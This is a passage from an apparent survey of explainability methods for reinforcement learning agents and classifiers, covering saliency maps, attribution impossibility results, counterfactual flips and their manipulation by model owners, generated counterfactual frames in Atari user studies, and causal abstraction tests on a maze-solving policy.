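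The second came from Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man, in which the displayed score was often as bright on the map as the player's own figure. Perhaps the agent used the score to keep its place in a memorised route. The researchers tampered with the display by resetting it to zero every so often, showing random numbers, freezing it, or counting down from 3,000. The agent's rewards changed, typically because it died early, and the damage varied with the kind of tampering, but the score stayed about equally bright on the map. The correlation between the change in reward and the change in brightness was only 0.041 to 0.274.

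The third was that enemies light up as they approach the player, which would suggest that the agent watches for the nearest ones. This pattern had seemed obvious by eye, but the researchers did not find it when they measured it. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between an enemy's distance and its brightness ranged from −0.298 to 0.119 across five enemies. When the researchers moved the enemies themselves, it ranged from −0.063 to 0.039.

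These experiments weaken the inferences drawn from the maps more than they disprove the claims about the agents. Atrey and colleagues measured whether the tunnel stayed bright on the map, but not where the agent sent the ball, so the agent might still aim at tunnels. In Amidar, the map correctly showed that the displayed score affected the agent, but it could not show how, or which kinds of tampering would do harm. Atrey and colleagues conclude that maps are good for suggesting hypotheses but bad for confirming them, which seems fair.

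Practice has changed slowly since then. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still describes saliency maps for game agents as mainly an exploratory tool. In *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) report that researchers now commonly remove the features an explanation marks as critical and check whether the agent does worse. They also note that such methods often cover only low-level features and do not explain higher-level decisions.

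It is easy to tell the same stories about flips. A flip shows only that the action changes in one frame. If the smallest flip in a Breakout frame happened to fill in part of the tunnel, saying that the agent had been aiming for the tunnel would be a claim about what it does in other frames, where the tunnel is elsewhere.

### When attributions are no better than guessing

People who read an attribution usually want to know what would happen if a feature changed. They may ask whether a higher income would raise an applicant's score, or whether a watermark on an X-ray affects the diagnosis. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that no one can rely on a large family of methods to answer such questions. The family has two properties:

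- **Complete:** the attributions of all the features add up to the policy's score on the input minus its average score over the baseline.
- **Linear:** if the score is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature gets the attribution it would have if its function were the whole policy.

Both properties sound desirable, and SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both. The theorem treats the reader as choosing between two hypotheses about how the score responds to one feature near the current input, for instance that it rises or that it falls. Let p be the reader's chance of being right when the first hypothesis is true, taking the least favourable policy, and let q be the same for the second. If the reader sees only the attribution, then

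p + q ≤ 1.

Tossing a coin gives p = q = ½, which already reaches the limit.

To see why, suppose a bank scores applicants on income alone. Completeness then requires income's attribution to equal the applicant's score minus the baseline average. If two scoring rules both give someone earning 30,000 a score of 34 and both average 40 over the baseline, income gets −6 under each. Yet around 30,000, the score can rise with income under one rule and fall under the other. Whatever a rule does near this applicant, the scores of people with very different incomes can be adjusted to bring the average back to 40. Linearity extends the argument to policies with many inputs, because when such a policy depends on only one input, that input must get the same attribution as in the one-input case.

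The theorem assumes that the baseline includes inputs outside the neighbourhood in question, and that the range of possible policies is rich enough to contain rules like these two, as it is for neural networks of reasonable size. It rules out a guarantee, but it is a worst-case result, and the networks that training actually produces might avoid the worst case.

Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on eight datasets, with ten networks for each. They varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and tested whether attributions predicted which direction would raise the output and which features moved it unusually far. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better than guessing on some of the five tabular datasets, but no method did much better on the three image datasets.

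The inference can hold under stronger assumptions. If the policy is a weighted sum, all these methods recover its behaviour. The plain gradient is reliable for any policy that has one, for small enough input changes. Otherwise, the investigator can try the changes directly. In one example with ten features and a limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 evaluations detect over 90% of cases in which a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, with no false alarms. The same limit does not make SHAP or Integrated Gradients reliable.

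This theorem does not cover flips, which have no baseline and do not divide a total among features. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) proved results for tabular data that do cover them. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of decisions on other inputs that the original decision alone left open. If the policy might be any continuous function, any finite number of inputs that merely flip the decision is uninformative, because the decision could switch back arbitrarily close to each one. A true smallest flip is informative, because every input closer to the original must get the original decision. However, they point out that practical searches are not guaranteed to find the smallest flip.

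However, the true smallest flip guarantees the same stability in every direction. If the smallest flip has length 2 and consists entirely of extra income, the bank would also keep its decision after any change shorter than 2 in the time field, or in any mixture of the two. So the flip shows how stable the decision is, which is useful, but knowing this reveals very little about which feature drives the decision.

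To learn more from a flip, an investigator has to know that the policy is fairly simple. For example, if the score cannot change faster than a known rate, an investigator who knows the score at the flipped input can be sure that inputs close to it flip too. Gradients need a similar assumption. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient is uninformative if it may change arbitrarily fast, because it might be reliable only for changes smaller than the distance to any other input of interest.

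### Adding the same amount to every score

Policies with several actions often turn their scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, which gives action a the probability

exp(s(a, x)) / (the sum of exp(s(b, x)) over all actions b).

Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, point out that adding the same function g(x) to every score leaves every probability and decision unchanged, because exp(g(x)) multiplies both the numerator and denominator of the softmax and cancels. But the gradient of each score changes by the gradient of g, and g can be any differentiable function.

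A CoinRun agent could add 100 times the brightness of one sky pixel to the scores of all nine actions. A gradient map of the score for "right" would highlight that pixel, even though it has no effect on what the agent does. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) demonstrates this by altering a photograph classifier. For a picture with a football, the GradCAM map computed from the raw scores highlighted the upper left corner, while the map computed from the probabilities was the same as before the alteration.

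This does not affect flips, because they depend only on the gaps between scores, and adding g to both scores leaves the gap between them unchanged. The altered agent therefore has the same flips as the original, at the same distances. Maps are also unaffected if researchers compute them from the probabilities or from the gap between two actions' scores. Many researchers do not do this. For example, Atrey and colleagues describe the maps used for game agents as measuring changes in the raw scores.

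Srinivas and Fleuret's second trick also works on gradients of the loss, the measure of error that training reduces. It adds a tiny, fast ripple to a function, which barely changes the function's value but can greatly change its slope. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000b) to the earlier policy's score, 3a + b − 6, moves the score by at most 0.01, but the slope for b, which was 1, then varies between −9 and 11 as b changes.

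The ripple barely changes the smallest Euclidean flip. Its length was 0.632 without the ripple and must lie between 0.629 and 0.636 with it, in a direction within about 8 degrees of the old one. But a search that follows gradients may do much worse and return a different flip. If the slope for b happened to be −9 at the starting point, DeepFool's first step would lower b when it should raise it.

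Gradients often look meaningful even though they can easily be made meaningless. Srinivas and Fleuret suggest that this is because the score for a class partly reflects what pictures of that class look like, which need not be what separates it from other classes. They trained some networks to make the score reflect the pictures more, and one to make it reflect them less. Gradient maps became better at picking out unimportant pixels when the score reflected the pictures more, and worse when it reflected them less. Gradients from the networks trained to reflect the pictures more were even better than an ordinary network's own gradients at finding the pixels that the ordinary network could do without. A map's usefulness may therefore depend largely on the pictures and less on the particular network it is meant to explain.

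### Gaming the search for a flip

Companies may want their explanations to look good. Some auditors use flips to check for discrimination, by comparing how much people from different groups would have to change to get a better decision. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) showed how a model's owner could cheat this audit. They trained networks so that the usual searches find equally distant flips for both groups, but find a much closer one for the favoured group if its members first make a small, specific change to their data. In one example, the change was half a year of age.

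The table gives average distances for networks that predict whether a community has violent crime. Slack and colleagues treated mostly Black communities as the protected group and trained a separate network to fool each search method.

| Search method | Protected group | Favoured group | Favoured group, after the small change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues' search | 35.68 | 35.31 | 1.76 |
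| The same, altering fewer features | 54.16 | 52.05 | 22.59 |
| Search guided by typical examples | 22.35 | 22.65 | 8.50 |
| Search for several varied flips | 49.62 | 42.63 | 9.57 |

An auditor looking at the first two columns would see little or no discrimination in most rows. The networks were 77.9% to 81.1% accurate, compared with 81.2% for an ordinary network, so the auditor would not detect them by their accuracy either. On data about credit applicants, where the search could alter only 7 features instead of 99, most of the reductions were about twofold.

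The trick works because these searches move step by step towards a better answer and stop at a local minimum. The network is trained so that a search from the original data stops far away, while a search from the slightly altered data stops nearby. The distances in the last column are also measured from the original data, so in the first row a flip existed at a distance of 1.76, but the search from the original data returned one twenty times further away. The search that Carlini and colleagues tested on an honestly trained network came far closer to the smallest flip, so how much to trust a search depends on who trained the network and what they stood to gain.

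Adding random noise to the search's starting point was the most effective defence. It cut the favoured group's advantage under the first method to 1.2 times, although the network's accuracy fell to 75.3%. Letting the search alter fewer features and using a smaller network also helped. Slack and colleagues also call for searches that are guaranteed to find the smallest change that flips the decision.

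Such a guarantee would stop this trick, but an owner could still plant a decoy. Suppose a lender wants to hide that its rule depends on postcode. It could add a field like the unused staff code, weighted so heavily that filling it in is always the smallest change that flips the decision. An exact search would then always report that field instead of the postcode. An auditor might well notice a strange field on a form, but in a network that reads images, thousands of off-data directions could act as decoys without anyone seeing them.

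## Limiting flips to realistic states: tests on game-playing agents

A decoy can be hidden in an off-data direction only if the search for a flip is allowed to leave the range of ordinary inputs. Many researchers therefore restrict the search to realistic inputs, such as frames that could have come from the game. Most of them want counterfactual explanations, but an unrestricted search also produces adversarial examples, which usually explain very little.

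### One search with two results

Written out, the search that Wachter and colleagues use minimises

λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′),

where f is the policy's score, y′ is the score they want and λ is the weight of the penalty for missing it, which they raise in steps.

The earlier policy has the score 3a + b − 6 and its boundary at 0. When a and b both equal 1, the score is −2. If d is the squared Euclidean distance and λ = 1, the search raises a by 0.55 and b by 0.18, which leaves the score at −0.18. With λ = 100, it raises a by 0.60 and b by 0.20, which brings the score within 0.002 of the boundary. This is the smallest flip by Euclidean distance, and DeepFool, a method designed to fool classifiers, reaches the same point in one step.

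Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, showed that the two methods coincide when the score is a weighted sum near the input, both methods use Euclidean distance, the target is the boundary itself, and the penalty has a suitable value. The researchers found the same for another standard attack. They also ranked the features by how much each method changed them, using models that predicted people's incomes or whether to release defendants on bail. The rankings from Wachter and colleagues' search had average correlations of 0.88 to 0.97 with those from the two attacks.

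Wachter and colleagues called an adversarial example "a counterfactual by a different name", but gave two reasons why it explains so little. Attacks tend to make small changes to many inputs, while a person can only follow changes to a few. The altered pictures also lie slightly outside the space of real images, so they do not describe a possible world. The team's own search had this second problem with the law students' data, which recorded race as 0 or 1. The search returned values such as 0.3 and −0.4 until they restricted race to the two recorded values.

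### When a flip counts as an explanation

Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, reject both reasons. Changing a single pixel alters as few inputs as possible, often visibly, but the resulting flip is still baffling. Adversarial pictures can work even after someone prints them and photographs the printouts with a poor camera, so they are clearly possible. Browne and Swift argue that the difference is whether the change has a meaning people can name. Income and grade average have such a meaning, but the redness of one pixel does not, even though a network receives all of them as numbers in a list.

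They suggest that flips could explain image classifiers if researchers knew what the units inside the network stood for. The explanation might then be that a picture would have counted as a car if the unit for hubcaps had been more active. But they acknowledge that units with a clear meaning seem to be the exception. For example, one unit that researchers examined responded to cats, foxes and cars.

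Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that adversarial examples can use named features too. A loan applicant might trick a lender's system by declaring two more pets than they own. Other researchers have produced flips of images that do seem meaningful. He proposes two other differences:

- **Relation to the true label:** an adversarial example has to get the wrong answer, while a counterfactual explanation can get a right or a wrong one. Suppose a program that reads digits never makes a mistake. The nearest picture to a 3 that it reads as a 9 really is a 9, so this program has counterfactual explanations but no adversarial examples.
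- **Tolerance about closeness:** a counterfactual explanation has to be the closest input that gets a different decision, while an adversarial example only has to be close enough. Suppose the closest flip raises an applicant's income, and a slightly more distant one also changes their gender. If gender has no effect on the decision, the more distant flip would wrongly suggest that it does.

Neither definition is about what the policy uses. Filling in the bank's unused staff-code field is the closest flip, so it counts as a counterfactual explanation. Whether it is also an adversarial example depends on whether the bank ought to have made the loan. The idea of a true label is also hard to apply to game-playing agents, because two actions may be equally good.

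The staff-code field also has a name, so Browne and Swift's criterion would not rule it out. A name still helps an investigator decide what to check next. In this case, they could search old applications for staff codes and find none.

### Letting a generator draw the flip

Researchers usually keep flips realistic by using a generative model, a network trained on many real examples to produce new ones like them. The search adjusts the model's compact description of a frame, and the model generates a new frame from the adjusted description. This makes faint noise hard to produce, because the model has learnt to generate only the kinds of things that appear in real frames.

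Attackers use generative models too. Pawelczyk and colleagues compared a generator-based method for explanations with one for attacks, and proved that both solve the same problem if they share a generator and no feature has to stay fixed. In experiments on income and bail data, the two methods ranked the features similarly, with average correlations of 0.90 to 1.00. When one method used a generator and the other followed gradients in the original inputs, the correlations were 0.57 to 0.86. Which features changed therefore depended more on whether a method used a generator than on whether it was meant for explanation or attack.

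This is also the remedy's main drawback, because the result now depends on the generator as well as the policy. Generators often lose small objects. If one left out the bullets whenever it redrew a frame, bullets would seem to matter to every decision. Olson, Khanna and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, had to adjust their training to keep the bullets in Space Invaders, where the player shoots at descending aliens. In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, their generator once drew two submarines, although no training frame contained more than one.

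A generator can also produce states that break the rules of the environment. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) tests four methods on an agent that moves bikes between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing scheme. The agent's input has 38 features, such as the weather and the number of bikes at each station. The paper checks the flips against three simple rules, one of which is that a station cannot hold more bikes than its capacity. The generator's flips obeyed all three rules in only 82% of cases and changed 69% of the features on average.

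The other three methods searched among states the agent could have reached by acting differently, and measured distance partly by the number of actions needed. One started from an earlier state and looked for past actions that would have led to a different decision now. Like STACHE's exact search, these methods return only states that can occur, so all their flips obeyed the rules. The most thorough one changed 31% of the features but took more than three minutes per flip. The generator took less than a millisecond per flip, after about 16 hours of training.

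A reachable flip can still be hard to interpret. The two faster searches changed 57% and 59% of the features, presumably because much else in the scheme changes while bikes move. With so many differences, it is hard to tell which changed the decision.

### An agent that could not see its own ship

To find out whether generated flips help people, Olson and colleagues built an agent with a known flaw. They trained two agents on Space Invaders, one of which could not see the strip of the screen that shows the player's ship. The flawed agent needed more training but reached nearly the same average score, and people could not reliably identify it by watching it play. The researchers had tried hiding other things, but those flaws were too obvious or made no difference. For example, an agent that could not see bullets spent most of its time under the barriers.

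Their method produces a flip in three steps:

1. An encoder reduces the frame to 16 numbers. Training discourages it from keeping any information about which action the agent would choose.
2. The method adjusts the agent's own internal summary of the frame until the agent would prefer a different action, and records the new probabilities of all the actions.
3. A generator redraws the frame from the 16 numbers and the new probabilities.

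The generator has learnt from the agent's play how frames vary with these probabilities, so it should redraw only what tends to change with the agent's choice of action.

Thirty people who were not experts in machine learning played the game, watched a video of each agent and said which one they thought had a malfunction. They then looked at ten flips for each agent and noted which objects it seemed to pay attention to. After seeing a tally of their own notes, they answered again. The share who picked the blind agent rose from 57% to 90%, and the share who could say what was wrong with it rose from 0% to 60%. Guessing among the four options (aliens, bullets, ship and barriers) would have been right 25% of the time.

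The clue was that the ship never moved in any of the blind agent's generated frames, while other objects did. To make the changes easy to see, Olson and colleagues used a stronger setting for the blind agent's generator than for most of their agents, which may have made the clue easier to notice.

Another 30 people saw real frames instead. For each original frame, the researchers searched 25 million frames of play for those in which the agent had taken a different action, and chose the one with the most similar internal summary. These frames were realistic, but the share of people who picked the blind agent fell from 63% to 47%, a drop that could be due to chance. Even among so many frames, the nearest one often differed a lot from the original. Some had many more or fewer aliens, and in at least one of the blind agent's frames the ship had moved, which hid the flaw.

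Realism alone was therefore not enough to help people. In a separate test, 30 people rated frames from 1 (completely fake) to 6 (completely real). The generated frames were more useful but averaged 4.00, while real frames averaged 4.97.

### Three Pacman agents with different rewards

Finding a blind spot is easier than working out what an agent is trying to achieve. In *GANterfactual-RL*, Huber, Demmler and colleagues (2023) tried the harder task with three Pacman agents. One had the game's usual reward, which is highest for eating ghosts after they turn blue. Another earned reward only for eating power pills, which turn the ghosts blue. The third earned a small reward for every step it survived.

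In their example of what a flip might add, an agent takes a long route to a pill, either because it is avoiding a ghost or because it has not recognised the short route. In a generated frame without the ghost, the agent takes the short route, which suggests that it was avoiding it.

Their method sorts frames by the action the agent chose and trains a generator to turn a frame from one group into a frame from another. Training rewards the generator when the new frame looks real, when a second network trained to predict the agent's action predicts the target group's action, and when changing the frame back restores the original. Training never tests the generated frames on the agent, so the second network can predict the new action for a frame that doesn't change what the agent does.

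Huber and colleagues then gave the generated frames to the agents and counted how often each agent took the intended action. They tested frames from Olson and colleagues' earlier method in the same way, including on the two agents from the Space Invaders study.

| Agent | Newer method | Earlier method |
|---|---|---|
| Pacman, usual reward | 59% | 28% |
| Pacman, power pills | 49% | 20% |
| Pacman, survival | 46% | 20% |
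| Space Invaders, normal | 70% | 18% |
| Space Invaders, blind to its ship | 53% | 17% |

Even with the newer method, a large share of the "flips" did not produce the action they were supposed to explain. The rate also depended on how the researchers prepared the training frames. When they did not remove duplicates and balance the actions, the 59% in the first row fell to 45% for the same agent.

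The generated frames were not the smallest changes that would flip the decision either. In Pacman, the newer method altered between 27% and 55% of the pixel values on average, mostly by very small amounts. Freiesleben's point about closeness applies here, since some of these changes may have had nothing to do with the decision.

In the user study, people saw five frames from each agent's play and chose up to two objects that mattered most to its strategy. They scored a point for an agent if they named the object its reward favoured and no others, except possibly Pacman. Picking one of the five objects other than Pacman at random would score 0.6 out of 3 on average. The 30 people who saw no flips averaged 0.8, the 28 who saw flips from the earlier method averaged 1.18, and the 23 who saw flips from the newer method averaged 1.65.

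This is the best evidence that generated flips can help people see what an agent pursues, but the groups may not be fully comparable. Huber and colleagues recruited 30 people for each group and excluded those who never looked at the flips, gave nonsensical answers or finished much too quickly. They excluded nobody from the group without flips but seven people from the group with the newer method, so the remaining people in that group may have been more careful.

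Huber and colleagues also compare their result with an earlier study of saliency maps, in which people with maps scored 37% of the maximum on a similar task and the maps helped no more than the frames alone. The paper gives 50% for people with the newer flips, although 1.65 out of 3 is 55%. Either figure favours flips, but the scores come from different experiments. The gap between them is weaker evidence than the finding that flips improved on the frames alone in this study and maps did not in the earlier one.

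Better understanding did not help people choose an agent for a job. When Huber and colleagues asked which of two agents would score more points or survive longer, flips made no significant difference. The survival agent lasted about 6,490 steps on average but scored 944 points, while the agent with the usual reward lasted 708 steps and scored 2,036. The researchers suggest that people often expect an agent that survives longer to score more. People can know that an agent avoids ghosts without knowing how well that strategy works. They were also no more satisfied with flips than with plain frames, and some complained about flaws in the pictures.

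More fundamentally, the correct answers in the marking scheme came from the training rewards, but an agent may not aim at what earned it reward, as the CoinRun agents showed. The power-pill agent might have learnt a route that happens to pass the pills. To find out, the researchers would have had to move the pills and see whether the agent followed them. In Space Invaders, by contrast, they knew that the blind agent could not see its ship because they had hidden it themselves.

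### Pictures that helped without flipping the decision

Surprisingly, the table shows that the earlier method's pictures helped people find the blind Space Invaders agent even though they produced the intended action only 17% or 18% of the time. The game has six actions, so pictures unrelated to the intended action would produce it about 17% of the time.

The test may have caused some of these failures. The agents receive four frames at once so that they can detect movement, but the generator draws only one. Huber and colleagues repeated that frame four times, so the agent received a game in which nothing moved. This never happens in ordinary play and might change an agent's action regardless of what the frame contains. But the newer method reached 53% and 70% on the same agents under the same conditions, so most of the earlier method's failures must have another cause.

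Huber and colleagues point out that the earlier method's generator learns to redraw frames from the encoder's numbers and the agent's action probabilities, but nothing in its training checks that the agent would act differently on the new frame. The method is good at separating the parts of a frame that vary with the agent's choices from the parts that do not. The blind agent's choices had little to do with where its ship was, so the ship stayed in place in the redrawn frames. People only had to notice which object never changed, which they could do whether or not the new frame flipped the agent's decision.

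The pictures therefore worked more like a summary of which objects go with which actions across many frames of play. Results from the group that saw real frames support this reading. Those frames came closer to being true flips, since the agent had actually taken a different action in them, while most of the pictures were not true flips. The real frames still helped people less, because so much else had changed that people could not see the pattern.

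This weakens the user studies as evidence for using flips to interpret agents. They show that people can learn something true about an agent from a set of generated pictures, but not that they learn it from the location of the decision boundary. A summary of correlations can also be wrong about causes. Suppose a blind agent always moved right for a few seconds at the start of each round and then went left. Its ship would usually be on the right when it began to move left, so a generator might move the ship whenever it redrew a frame for "left". People would then wrongly conclude that the agent was watching its ship.

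The newer method has a similar weakness, because its generator learns from a network that predicts the agent's actions. That network can use anything that tends to appear with an action, whether or not the agent responds to it. In principle, an investigator can correct for this by discarding every generated frame on which the agent does not take the intended action, then undoing the changes in the remaining frames one at a time to see which ones the new action depends on.

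### Finding shortcuts

Researchers also use realistic flips to find shortcuts, which are features that predict the right answer in the training data but have no real connection to it. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) describes several in image classifiers. One classifier recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, and another detected pneumonia from marks that differed between hospitals. If the flip for a picture of a horse removes the tag and leaves the horse unchanged, an investigator can see that the classifier relies on the tag.

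They compared ways of correcting such classifiers when data are scarce and the shortcut almost always matches the right answer. In one of their datasets, pictures of smiling people usually had a bold watermark and other pictures a faint one. Counterfactual knowledge distillation, which Bender had helped develop, worked most consistently. It generates flips and adds them to the training data to break the link between the shortcut and the label. For instance, a smiling face whose watermark has been faded would still be labeled "smiling".

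This kind of result is stronger evidence than a user study. If training on the flips makes a classifier more accurate on pictures where the shortcut leads to the wrong answer, the flips must have changed something the classifier was using. A flip built from leftover random weights would probably not have that effect. However, the experiments were on image classifiers, and nobody in the Pacman or Space Invaders studies tried to improve an agent by retraining it on its flips.

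Some recent work on agents uses "counterfactual" to mean a change in the agent's actions instead of its input. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Continuous Action Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Zhang and Feng (2025) look, for example, for slightly different insulin doses that would have controlled a simulated patient's blood sugar better. This can suggest a better treatment, but it does not reveal why the agent chose its original doses.

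Realistic flips are least useful for detecting shortcuts that always work in the training data. A generator trained on frames from the original CoinRun levels would have no examples of a coin away from the right-hand wall, so it would tend to draw the coin and the wall together or leave both out. If adding both made the agent run right, an investigator might conclude that it was going for the coin. A frame with the coin in the middle of the level would show whether the agent was responding to the coin or the wall, but a search limited to realistic frames would exclude it.

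## Causal abstraction: checking which internal variable carries the decision

Suppose an investigator builds a frame with the coin in the middle of the level, and the agent changes course. Moving the coin changed activity in the units that detect coins, in the partly overlapping set of units that detect ledges, and in everything the network computes from either. Any of these changes could have caused the new action. The input change alone cannot show which one did, because it enters at the first layer and alters everything after it.

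Two networks can give the same output for every possible input and still work differently inside. In *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021) use the example of a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. One network might add x and y first and then z, while another might add y and z first and then x. Because their totals always match, an investigator can't tell them apart by changing the input and has to intervene inside the network.

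### Swapping one internal value

A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from the others. Causal abstraction is the relation between a network and a simple causal model that correctly describes it. Each variable in the model corresponds to a part of the network, and intervening on the variable has the same effect as intervening on that part. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) expresses this as a requirement that intervening on the network and then translating the result into the simple model must give the same answer as translating first and then intervening on the simple model.

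Geiger and colleagues write down a causal model, choose a location in the network for each of its variables, and use interchange interventions to check whether the network matches the model. In an interchange intervention, or swap, the investigator runs the network on a source input and records the activity at one location, then runs it on a base input with the recorded activity pasted in at that location.

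Suppose a network adds x, y and z, and location L is thought to hold x + y. With (1, 2, 3) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source, the swap should replace 3 with 9, and the network should output 9 + 3 = 12. But the output would also be 12 if L held y + z, because the swap would replace 5 with 11, giving 1 + 11. A swap can only distinguish the two hypotheses if they predict different outputs. With (4, 5, 9) as the source, the first predicts 12 and the second predicts 15.

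For a causal model C with variable S, and a network N with location L, the full requirement is that

C(base, with S taken from the source) = N(base, with L taken from the source)

for every pair of inputs. Large networks rarely manage this. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) therefore uses interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's output matches the causal model's prediction.

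A network can answer every input correctly and still give wrong outputs when its internal values are swapped between inputs. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes a small network that takes two true-or-false inputs and is correct in all four cases. The causal model has two internal variables, and each can be tested on 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps. Six of them give the wrong output, so the accuracy on swaps is 26/32, or 81.25%.

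A variable need not sit in a few neurons of its own. It may correspond to a set of directions that each involve many neurons. If the columns of a matrix R are such directions, at right angles to each other and of length 1, the swap replaces the base activity h with

h + R(Rᵀh′ − Rᵀh),

where h′ is the source activity. This changes h only along the chosen directions. A method called distributed alignment search finds R by gradient descent, adjusting it until the swaps produce the outputs that the causal model predicts. The search is therefore trying to make the hypothesis succeed, which becomes important below.

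### Coin or end of the level

In a hypothetical version of CoinRun, the agent starts in the middle of the level and can go left or right, and the end may be on either side. In training, the coin is always at the end. Under the coin hypothesis, the policy computes which side the coin is on and goes there, while under the end hypothesis, it computes which side the end is on and goes there. Both hypotheses fit the policy's behavior on every training level.

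Three levels are enough to test them:

- **Level 1:** coin right, end right.
- **Level 2:** coin left, end left.
- **Level 3:** coin left, end right. This never occurs in training.

Suppose activity at one location in the network, K, changes when only the coin moves (levels 1 and 3) but not when only the end of the level moves (levels 2 and 3). Activity at another location, W, does the opposite. So K follows the coin and W follows the end. The same network may well contain both, since a CoinRun agent can detect a coin and still run past it. The table gives the predicted action for each test.

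| Base level | Swap | Coin hypothesis | End hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | right | right |
| 2 | none | left | left |
| 3 | none | left | right |
| 1 | K and W from level 2 | left | left |
| 1 | K from level 2 | left | right |
| 1 | W from level 2 | right | left |
| 1 | W from level 3 | right | right |

Copying K and W together from level 2 can't distinguish the hypotheses, because both predict the same action. Copying either variable alone can, even though levels 1 and 2 are both ordinary training levels. Copying W from level 3 should not change the action under either hypothesis. If it does, W must carry something besides the position of the end.

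The investigator needs level 3, or something like it, to find out what K and W follow, because on training levels both follow "left or right". The agent's action on level 3 also separates the hypotheses, much as moving the coin did in the original CoinRun experiment. But the agent might go left there because an end wall without a coin beside it looks like an obstacle. The coin hypothesis would then predict the behaviour correctly for the wrong reason, and copying K into level 1 would expose the mistake.

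The accuracy score needs a baseline because even a completely false hypothesis can score 50%. Suppose the agent heads for the end and ignores K completely. Levels 1 and 2 give four ordered pairs, counting each level paired with itself. The coin hypothesis wrongly predicts a change of action in two of them and correctly predicts no change in the other two.

### Redirecting an agent in a maze

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) made swaps like these in a 3.5-million-parameter policy network that Langosco and colleagues had trained to guide a mouse to cheese. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five area at the top right of the maze. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the top-right corner.

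In about 5,000 mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner split at some square, the mouse reached the cheese 71.4% of the time, so neither "goes to the cheese" nor "goes to the corner" describes the policy by itself. A simple statistical model predicted the outcome with 82.4% accuracy from three distances: the distance from the cheese to the corner, the straight-line distance from that square to the cheese, and the path distance from that square to the cheese. Straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after accounting for path length.

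A layer about halfway through the network has 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of activity. Mini and colleagues looked at these channels and picked out 11 that seemed to mark where the cheese was. They then replaced the activity in those 11 channels with activity from another maze. Across 200 mazes, this changed the most probable action at the point where the routes split 40% of the time when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and 11% of the time when it was in the same place.

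The gap is good evidence that the network uses these channels to locate the cheese. The 40% counts every change of action, whether or not the new cheese position would predict it, so it is not an accuracy score. A swap also shouldn't always change the action, since the new position may lie along the same route. The 11% shows that the channels also carry something other than the cheese's position.

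Mini and colleagues then edited a single activation out of 32,768. When they set one cell in one of the 11 channels to +5.5, the mouse often ignored the real cheese and went to the matching part of the maze. The position of the edited cell predicts where the mouse will go over a whole series of decisions, whereas an arbitrary flip, such as the one a single pixel causes in Breakout, offers no such prediction.

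The edits gave only partial control over where the mouse went. To measure this control, the researchers removed the cheese, aimed the edit at each square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the actions leading directly there. In 13-by-13 mazes, this averaged 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 when they edited all 11 channels. At 0.647 per step, the mouse would follow a ten-step path only about 1.3% of the time. Squares far from the usual route to the corner were the hardest to target. Moving the real cheese worked better than any edit, so the network must have other ways of tracking it.

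In another experiment, the researchers recorded how activity in this layer changed when cheese was present. Subtracting that difference made the mouse much less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it a second time had no effect. If the difference set how strongly the policy favours cheese, doubling it should have made the mouse more likely to go there. The result fits better with the difference signalling where the cheese is. This supports the claim that the policy uses the cheese's position, but doesn't show how the policy weighs cheese against the corner.

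### Learning the simple model from perturbed actions

All of these tests start with a hypothesis that somebody has thought of. Kekić, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Nonlinear Causal Reductions to Explain Reinforcement Learning Policies*, learn the simple model from data instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Let the trained agent act, but add a small random shift to each action before it takes effect.
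2. Record the states, actions and total reward of many such episodes.
3. Fit a model with one cause, Z, and one effect, the total reward. One function summarises an episode's states and actions as Z, and another translates the shifts in the actions into a shift in Z.

The goal of the fitting is the same consistency as before. Shifting the actions and then summarising the episode should give the same distribution as summarising the episode and then shifting Z.

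In one task, an agent had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. According to the learned model, the agent did better when it swung the pendulum clockwise, although the task is symmetrical. For another pendulum agent, the model predicted that more torque in the negative direction late in the episode would raise the reward. That agent often let the pendulum tip over at the top, and the extra torque would have prevented this. For a simulated table tennis robot, the model linked low rewards to swinging the arm forward too early and to balls that bounced close to the net. The link to the balls' bounce comes from comparing episodes, since changing the robot's actions cannot change how a ball arrives.

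Kekić and colleagues prove that if a perfectly consistent summary exists, it is the only one, apart from a change of scale or starting point. The proof assumes that noise adds to each variable, that the noise in the states and actions is independent of the noise in the rewards, that Z affects the reward, and that the noise distribution meets a technical condition. Real tasks will meet these conditions only roughly, and policies that receive images would first need some other description of their states.

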